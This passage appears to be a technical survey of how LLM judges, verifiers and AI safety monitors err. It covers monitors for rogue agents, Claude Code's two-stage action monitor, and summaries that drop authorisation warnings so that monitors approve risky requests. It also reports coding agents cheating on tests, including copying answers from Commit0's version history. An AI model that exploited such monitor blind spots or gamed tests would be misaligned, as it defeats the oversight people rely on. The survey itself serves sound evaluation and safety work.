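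A monitor that gives one verdict on a whole run has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but most of its alarms can still be false if the behavior it looks for is rare. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for rogue AI agents, a language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates, only 15% would be correct if 1% of cases were rogue, and under 2% if 0.1% were.

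### False positives in estimates of rare events

Measuring how common rare events are raises a similar problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. A single model labels each sampled item, so no errors pass from one model to another.

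The expected result comes from the earlier formula for a verifier's observed ratio, with violations in place of true claims. The table assumes that 0.1% of views really go to violating content.

| Violations detected | Harmless items wrongly labelled | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.09% |

Missed violations can lower the estimate by at most the true rate, but false positives can raise it to many times that rate. In the third row, just over half of the measured violations are false positives. The figures are illustrative because Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential.

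The distortion also changes as violations become rarer. The labeller in the third row would measure a true rate of 1% almost exactly, because its two kinds of error would cancel out. If the platform then reduced violations from 1% to 0.1% of views, the measured rate would fall only to 0.19%, so a tenfold reduction would look like a fivefold one.

Pinterest writes its prompts to keep false positives low, as long as the model still detects enough violations. When the measured rate jumps, the team relabels the same items, and experts review the positives that affect the estimate most. The false positives they find are usually borderline content, and few are entirely harmless.

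Checking that the false positive rate is low enough takes many harmless examples. If the rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless examples contains one false positive on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

### A judge with no connection to the alarm

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case where false alarms were not the problem. The study looked at an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent is in production, but a program generated the conversations studied. A single judge scored each conversation on how well the agent handled the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its answers, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic check, the gate, decided whether the conversation passed.

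In the first batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had captured two, a recall of 22% (confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Going by their numbering, the conversations in the first batch are also part of the second. Since the gate flagged none of them, the two captured problems probably came from a log of the judge's low scores.

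The gate missed the defects because it didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge wrote a bug note on 125 of 220 conversations, and none of these notes caused a failure. According to a keyword search, 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The rubric had no category for such problems, and the judge marked 113 of them under "brand voice".

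In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with the items added earlier to recognise the danger. This case was also classified under "brand voice".

The zero therefore reflects a poor rule for combining results. It doesn't show that errors built up along a chain, and it is little evidence of how well the judge detects defects. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge often detected the defects, and they recommend letting its notes trigger the gate.

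The judge may have raised many false alarms. It wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, but when two people read 80 conversations without seeing its output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. If those 80 are typical, most of the notes were either wrong or about something both readers had missed. Nobody compared the notes with human labels, so the judge's recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

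The gate's recall is also uncertain, because a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects and the program that generated the conversations overrepresented situations that are hard to judge. The gate might do somewhat better with real customers.

### Second stages that filter alarms

Some monitors chain their checks, which can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's potentially harmful actions before the agent carries them out. A first model call gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second call to the same model reasons about the same input, and the monitor blocks the action only if the second call also flags it.

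| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both calls | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second call removes about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 1% to 17%. The miss rate rises from 6.6% to 17%, but the latter figure is uncertain because the increase amounts to about five of the 52 actions.

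A false alarm also does less harm here than in the 50-claim example. If 0.4% of checks raise a false alarm and errors are independent, 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would have at least one. But a blocked action doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

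Anthropic made this monitor the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among their usual permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which reviewer would block more harmless ones.

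### Second stages that repeat alarms

A second stage is less useful if it mostly repeats the first one's conclusions. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested a pipeline in which six agents handle successive steps of an invented supply chain and each files a report. An auditor, a different language model, reads the reports and decides whether a defect exists and where it entered.

In 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm from any agent, the auditor raised no alarm either. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. It therefore filtered out far fewer false alarms than Anthropic's second call did. One likely reason is that Anthropic's second call receives everything the first one received, while Arslan's auditor relies mainly on what the agents wrote. The models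 and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

Arslan then tested the effect of the line in the reports in which an agent that raised an alarm named the step it suspected. The table shows how often the auditor found the true step in runs that contained a real defect and used GPT-4.1 mini for the agents.

| What the auditor read | No agent suspected the true step | An agent suspected the true step |
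|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| Reports without the suspected step | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| Original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

Removing the agents' suggestions helps the auditor when they are wrong and hurts it when they are right. With these figures, removing them improves the auditor's overall accuracy if more than about 26% of them are wrong. Claude Haiku's suggestions were wrong in 27% of cases, and removing them barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy, which was 63.2% with them and 63.5% without.

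### Summaries that lose a warning

A monitor often can't read everything, so designers shorten its input. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Including these made the monitor worse at catching dangerous actions, possibly because the agent's explanations influenced it. A fixed rule like this removes whole types of text and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a model that summarizes the input can also change the meaning of what it keeps.

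*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when a summary of a note keeps the statement that someone has authorised an action but drops the warning that nobody has verified this. The unconfirmed statement then looks like a fact. An extractor can make the same mistake when it turns "the agent says that X" into the claim "X".

Hu wrote 56 requests by hand. Forty were risky unless someone had verified the authorisation, and 16 were safe. Nine small open models and two hosted models acted as monitors. In the first test, each model judged alone, reading the note with or without the warning and its source. The table shows how often four of the models approved the risky requests.

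| Monitor | With the warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

Removing the warning matters only if the monitor pays attention to it, and Mistral-7B did not.

Ordinary summarising sometimes removed the warning, even though no one was trying to deceive the monitor. Summaries lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases. Notes that models compressed for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

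Hu also tested a full chain, in which one model summarised the note, a second compressed it for memory and a third decided whether to approve the request.

| Monitor | Risky requests approved, original note | After the chain | Safe requests refused, original note | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

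The chain made all three monitors approve both risky and safe requests much more often. For the first two, it narrowed the gap between the approval rates for safe and risky requests. Qwen2.5-14B had refused every request when given the original note, so it distinguished safe requests from risky ones only after the chain. The original note was therefore not always a good basis for decisions.

A better summariser did little to fix the problem. It kept some wording about the missing verification in 98% of summaries, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. In the summaries Hu examined, the authorisation came first and the warning had moved to the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorisation. An audit that only checks whether the wording is still present would miss this change.

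These rates come from a small set of requests and mostly from small, older models, so they may not apply to current models. However, Anthropic's monitor makes a related mistake. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

### Summaries that help reviewers

Summaries can also reveal problems that no single transcript shows. For example, asking an AI to click a button on a website may be an innocent test, but thousands of such requests may be part of advertising fraud. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, early 2025) describes a monitoring pipeline that summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The second summary cites individual interactions, so a human reviewer can check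 the originals before acting.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions, written by the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The ratings allowed minor errors and omissions, and they don't measure how often a summary kept a particular detail, such as Hu's warning. Omissions are also easy to overlook, as the experiments with clinical notes showed.

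In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) measured whether summaries help reviewers find problems. Their pipeline summarises each action of a coding agent in two short lines, converts the summaries to vectors and looks for kinds of action that are unusually common in one group, such as the runs of one model. It ranks the actions for a human reviewer but raises no alarms. The reviewer opens the originals and decides which actions are misconduct.

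The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating on a coding test.

| Test | With summaries | Without summaries | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

On SWE-bench, the method without summaries was no better than a random order. Raw actions contain file names and other project details, so the method may group them by project. A summary such as "search for a class definition" leaves out these details, so similar actions from different projects end up together. On the other two tests, the benefit of summaries was small compared with the variation between runs. Fixed rules determined which actions counted as cheating, so the numbers only estimate a reviewer's effort.

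Zhong and colleagues also used the method to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0 that let agents copy the correct code from the project's version history. After the organisers removed that history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The different results for Hu and for Zhong and colleagues fit how each used summaries. Hu's monitors had to decide from the summary alone, so a warning left out of the summary could change the decision. In Hodoscope, a poor summary may delay a discovery, but the reviewer still judges the original action. Hodoscope may also miss misconduct that is equally common in all groups, or so rare that it occurs in only one run.

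### When the monitored system hides its own errors

Sometimes a monitor gives uninformative results because of a fault in the system it monitors. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested an early-stage system that checks accounting documents. The step that extracts fields from each document treated them all as invoices, including bank statements and shipping records. A later step was supposed to compare related documents but never received any.

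The researchers created documents for 100 fictional companies in two versions, one clean and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong total. Another 20 clean sets brought the total to 220 runs. The monitors were fixed rules and statistical tests that examined records of the system's processing. None used a language model, so neither a judge's errors nor a chain of judges can explain the results.

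One monitor checked whether the extracted fields matched the documents. It reported about 46 problems in every run, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and produced 10,057 of the experiment's 10,453 findings. Across all the monitors, the researchers could not distinguish clean runs from faulty ones.

An alarm based on this monitor would catch every faulty run and also flag every clean one. In the earlier formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 would be zero, so the alarm rate would be the same with or without the planted errors. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the number of findings is nearly the same in both versions.

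The findings were still useful for locating the extraction defect. Boston and colleagues conclude that the defect masked the planted errors, and they expect monitoring to detect such errors once developers fix it, but they didn't test a repaired system. Since the monitors mostly measured properties such as missing fields, confidence and processing time, they might miss a wrong total even if extraction worked.

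Another monitor wrongly reported missing documents in every run, this time because of a fault in the test environment. The simulator had counted hidden files as documents, so the expected count was 20 when only 10 documents existed. These false findings made up 220 of the 243 findings that the system sent to human investigators.

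## Tests of statistical corrections and redesigned pipelines

An evaluator who knows how often a verifier errs can correct an average score afterwards without changing the pipeline. Collecting the terms in θ turns the earlier formula for the observed ratio into

p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)θ,

and solving for the true share of correct claims gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. In a large set of biographies like Maren's, where 80% of the claims are true, a verifier with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 accepts 78% of the claims, and the estimator recovers (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.80.

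The correction works only for averages over many claims. If the verifier accepts eight of the ten claims in a single biography, the corrected score is 0.83. If it accepts nine, the score is 1.00, and if it accepts all ten, the score is 1.17, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

The correction also becomes unstable as q0 + q1 approaches 1. An error of one point in p moves the estimate by 1.7 points when q0 + q1 is 1.6, and by ten points when it is 1.1. At 1 the formula divides by zero, since the verifier there accepts true and false claims equally often and its verdicts carry no information.

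In practice the evaluator has to estimate q0 and q1 from claims that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²,

where n is the number of claims the verifier checks, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of false and true claims with human labels. Running the verifier on more claims shrinks only the first term.

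The evaluator could also ignore the verifier and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than this average, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be at least 0.854. When both are 0.9, the correction is more precise only if the true share lies between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

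### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same human labels, but it takes the verifier's average verdict on the large set and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample. Suppose the verifier accepts 78% of all claims, and in a random labelled sample it accepts 79% while people accept 81%. The verifier is two points too low on the sample, so the estimate is 80%. PPI does not require estimating q0 or q1, or dividing by a small number.

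A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (verifier's average on the large set − verifier's average on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 leaves out the verifier. The method sets λ to minimise the variance, so a useless verifier gets almost no weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than PPI in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect and the labelled sample is random. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the two papers' variance formulas. It assumes that 80% of the claims are true and that there are 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited verdicts.

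| Verifier | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.95 | ±5.5 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | ±2.9 |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | ±5.5 | ±7.8 | ±5.2 | ±4.5 |
| q1 = 0.6, q0 = 0.6 | ±5.5 | ±33.9 | ±8.1 | ±5.5 |

In the middle row, using the verifier with tuned PPI helps about as much as adding 100 human labels, while Rogan-Gladen does worse than the human labels alone. The margins are calculated for independent claims and would be wider if several claims came from the same answer.

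Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as the labelled sample and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. The usual formula gives a narrower interval, about 0.25 wide, from the labelled human votes alone, so judges this weak seem to have saved no human work.

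PPI can give a wrong estimate when the labelled claims come from a different system. Suppose they come from an older, worse system with only half its claims true. The same verifier accepts 60% of those claims, ten points too many, so PPI lowers the observed 0.78 to 0.68. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.80, because it uses only q0 and q1, which we assume are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations. PPI therefore suits labels from a fresh random sample of the texts under evaluation, and Rogan-Gladen suits reused labels if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

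### Claims that never reach the verifier

These methods start from a fixed set of items, each with a true label. In a decomposed evaluation, extraction determines the items. If the extractor drops both false claims from biographies like Maren's, the verifier accepts 90% of the remaining claims and Rogan-Gladen returns 1.00. That is the correct precision for the extracted claims, but the biographies' precision is 0.80. Labelling more extracted claims wouldn't reveal the error.

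The calibration sample therefore has to include whole responses. People read each sampled response, list its claims themselves and check them, which gives a human score to compare with the pipeline's. PPI works on such scores as well as on yes-or-no labels. If the pipeline averages 0.86 on 100 sampled responses and people average 0.80, the evaluator subtracts 0.06 from the pipeline's average on the full set. This difference combines errors from extraction, retrieval, verification and aggregation.

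Such a sample costs more per label and doesn't show which step went wrong, so a second sample of extracted claims is still useful for checking the verifier. The correction also doesn't change the scores of individual answers. The human scores depend on the annotators' own claim lists, which can differ a lot, as Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím found with readers' comments.

### Error rates measured on another system

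Measuring q0 and q1 once and reusing them for every system saves labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), gives the bias that results. If the verifier's rates on the new system are really q1′ and q0′, the corrected score is off by

[θ(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′)] / (q0 + q1 − 1).

In the earlier example, the second system, which has a plainer style (75% of its claims true, q1′ = 0.95, q0′ = 0.6), scored 0.81 before correction, and the better system scored 0.78. Correcting both scores with the better system's rates gives 0.85 and 0.80. The ranking is still wrong, and the gap has grown from three points to five.

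This can happen even when a judge doesn't know which system it is grading, if it does worse on some kinds of output and one system produces them more often. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself is the cause.

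In their own simulation of four agents, reused error rates gave a bias of up to 0.245 and never produced the correct ranking in 250 repetitions. Measuring separate rates for each kind of run required many labels. With 48 kinds, the average error was 18.8 points with 600 labels and still 7.7 points with 4,800. When people labeled a random 12% of the runs being evaluated, the average error fell to about two points. This audit resembles PPI. A model predicts each run's human label, and the audited runs correct the predictions, weighted by the inverse of their chance of selection. The average stays unbiased even if the model predicts poorly, as long as the selection chances are known and the human labels are correct. The simulations met those conditions by design, and the audit has not yet been tested with real agents and live judges.

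Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | Tuned PPI |
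|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |

Correcting with shared rates made every comparison worse than using the uncorrected scores, and every confidence interval excluded the true gap. Using separate rates removed most of the bias, but in biology the interval with Mistral Large ran from −0.635 to +0.528. Tuned PPI gave the correct direction of the gap in biology but overstated its size almost threefold.

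Fiedler recommends estimating q0 + q1 − 1 for each model before trusting a correction. In biology, this would have given a clear warning, because Mistral Large's value was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In maths, the values did not differ significantly, but using shared rates for both models still made a near tie look like a clear win for Qwen.

### Variation from the choice of judge and prompt

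A corrected score still belongs to one judge with one prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes counting these choices as part of a score's uncertainty, under the name "total evaluation error". The evaluator runs a small pilot in which several judges grade the same items with several prompts, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variance each choice causes. In simplified form, the variance of the average score is

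item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + interaction terms,

for N items, V prompts and M judges. Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain N. If judges' average scores have a standard deviation of three points and the evaluator uses one judge, a 95% interval that allows for the choice of judge can't become narrower than about ±6 points.

Messing split the variance in three judges' assessments of 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, by source. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but some judges reacted to it more than others, which added 12.4%. These shares are rough because there were only three judges.

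In this test and one on political texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so accurate confidence intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each nearly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the standard error by only another 5%. The pilot matters because the main source of variance depends on the task. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, the choice of questions caused most of the variance.

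The method measures how much judges differ but does not correct mistakes they share. If every judge accepts the same false claim, the variance falls but the score is still wrong. The judges in Kohli's panel shared mistakes of this kind.

### Fitting claim size to the verifier

Statistical corrections leave the individual verdicts unchanged, so improving those requires changing the pipeline. Earlier repairs clean up the extractor's output, for example through a second model call that reviews the claim list or Core's removal of repeated claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, instead adjusted the size of the claims to suit the verifier.

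They measured a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has size 0 and one with four has size 2. Different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best with one fact per claim, and a smaller T5 model trained for the task did best with four.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, keeping the extractor and the verifier fixed. The network's reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, where confidence is the absolute difference between the verifier's probabilities for "true" and "false". Confidence can be computed without gold labels, and it correlated strongly with accuracy across their tests (0.88).

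For claims with two or four facts, the trained network raised confidence by 0.07 on average over four fixed splitting prompts. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 on texts by PerplexityAI, but lowered it on ChatGPT's four-fact claims.

| What the verifier received | Confidence, best fixed prompt | Confidence, trained network | Accuracy, best fixed prompt | Accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
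| Retrieved evidence | 0.639 | 0.644 | 0.887 | 0.652 |
| Worked examples | 0.744 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| The claim alone | 0.553 | 0.583 | 0.835 | 0.509 |

Confidence rose in every row while accuracy fell by 9 to 33 points. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a verifier too weak for ChatGPT's more complicated claims. The share of true claims may matter too. Several fixed prompts scored exactly 0.835, which is the accuracy the verifier would get by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of them were false. If the trained network made the verifier accept more claims, accuracy would fall on such a set and rise on one where most claims are true. Either way, a reward based on confidence can't correct errors that the verifier makes with high confidence.

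### Training the extractor on quality and agreement

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained the claim extractor. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 13,700 examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, the extractor finds the verifiable part, makes it self-contained, notes relations such as cause or attribution, and then splits it into claims. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that gave equal weight to correct formatting, a judge's checklist for the quality of each claim, and agreement between the verifier and a gold label for the sentence.

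The agreement part of the reward is 1 − (g − label)², where g is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the claims. If a false sentence (label 0) yields two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, g is 0.3 and the reward is 0.91. If the extractor had obscured the error, so that both claims scored 0.9, the reward would have been 0.19. Because it uses gold labels, this reward penalises the confident mistakes that a reward for confidence would encourage.

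The trained extractor reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75 across six tests, compared with 69.76 for VeriScore's prompt and 65.91 for Lu and colleagues' method. Some of the published values can't be macro-F1, so balanced accuracy is a safer comparison. For example, on the Bing Chat responses, Lu and colleagues' method correctly classified 94% of the supported texts and 8% of the unsupported ones. Those rates limit macro-F1 to about 56, but the published figure is 67.6.

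| Extractor | Claims per text | Biographies (average of four tests) | FELM | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 8.1 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 55.5 |
| Same model and prompt, untrained | 7.8 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.3 | 50.9 |

Training helped on biographies, which come from the same collection as the reinforcement-learning data. On longer answers, every method scored close to 50, the score expected from guessing, and training brought no clear gain. The untrained model's identical scores on FELM and Bing Chat may be a copying error, since two larger models also have identical pairs of scores. The comparison doesn't include a method that judges the text without splitting it, so it doesn't show whether splitting was worthwhile.

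Magomere and colleagues also trained an extractor without the worked examples and the checklist, rewarding only formatting and agreement. It learned to write fewer, larger claims. Its F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on biographies but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. The full recipe gave 73.2 and 67.2. The checklist thus seems to keep the extractor from adapting too closely to one verifier. But it grades only the claims the extractor writes, so omitting a claim does not lower the extractor's checklist score. The agreement reward penalises an omission only if it moves the verdict on the sentence away from its label.

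### One call with a confidence score

Another design does extraction, checking and aggregation in a single model call, so no step has to rely on another step's summary. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) applies this design to a recruitment company's rubrics, such as whether a generated text describes a candidate's experience correctly. The judge lists the claims, labels each against the source document and gives a verdict.

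On about 476 texts per rubric, GPT-4.1-mini was 0.2 to 10 points more accurate with this prompt than with a holistic one on four rubrics. On two others, its measured accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to human labels that were less strict than the new prompt. A review confirmed 67 outdated labels, but without scores on corrected labels, it is unclear how much of the drop was real.

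A program then reads the judge's written reasoning and estimates whether the verdict is right. It measures the share of steps that agree with the verdict, how one-sided the claim labels are, and the share of quotations that occur in the source. A simple regression, fitted to verdicts with known answers, combines these measures with features such as length and the number of hedging words. On three public datasets, the chance that a correct verdict got a higher confidence score than a wrong one was 72%, 74% and 91%. The model's probability for its own answer did no better than guessing, because it was almost always above 0.999.

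Evaluators can use the estimate to choose which verdicts a person should review. With GPT-5.4-mini on three factual rubrics, sending 18% to 23% of the verdicts to reviewers would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

The agreement measure works poorly when every claim must pass. A judge that correctly rejects the Maren biography marks eight claims as supported and two as unsupported, so only two of its ten steps agree with the verdict. This low agreement would make a correct verdict look doubtful. The regression can partly correct for this because it also uses the other features.

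The method mostly misses errors in which the reasoning is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, 59% of the judge's errors were of this kind. A claim that the judge leaves out of its list may also leave no sign in the reasoning.

### Summing diagnostics or sorting answers

A pipeline that produces several scores still has to turn them into a decision. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tried two ways of doing this in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. They scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven diagnostics, including logical validity and support from retrieved evidence. They first used a weighted sum of these scores as a training reward, but the trained model was no more accurate than one trained without the diagnostics.

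The reward had a safeguard against the usual problem with a sum, that a high score on one diagnostic can hide a low one on another. If logic or evidence scored below 0.5, the lower of the two replaced the sum, so this problem can't fully explain the result. The diagnostics also had little influence, since they could add at most 1 point to a reward that gave 3 for a correct final answer.

The second approach chose among answers the models had already written, without changing the models. For questions with retrieved documents, the default was the most common answer. The judge's preferred answer could replace it only if the preferred answer appeared word for word in the documents and the most common one did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly generated answer that did. For arithmetic, the system worked out a new answer and used it if its calculation passed a check.

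| How the answer was chosen | Arithmetic (500 questions) | Questions with documents (300) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Rule with evidence or calculation check | 58.2% | 17.3% |

The rule did significantly better than choosing the most common answer on both sets, but its lead over the judge's top choice could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.06). The comparison between summing and sorting is also uneven, because one approach trained a model while the other selected from finished answers and could bring in new ones. The check against the documents or the calculation, not the seven diagnostics, determined when an answer could be replaced.

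A limit on the judge may matter most when the judge is poor. On 30 further questions, the judge's preferred answer was right 10% of the time and the most common answer was right 20% of the time, a difference of three questions. The check rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents and accepts wrong answers that the documents happen to mention. For example, the wrong answer "Dubai" would pass as the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup if any retrieved page contained the word.
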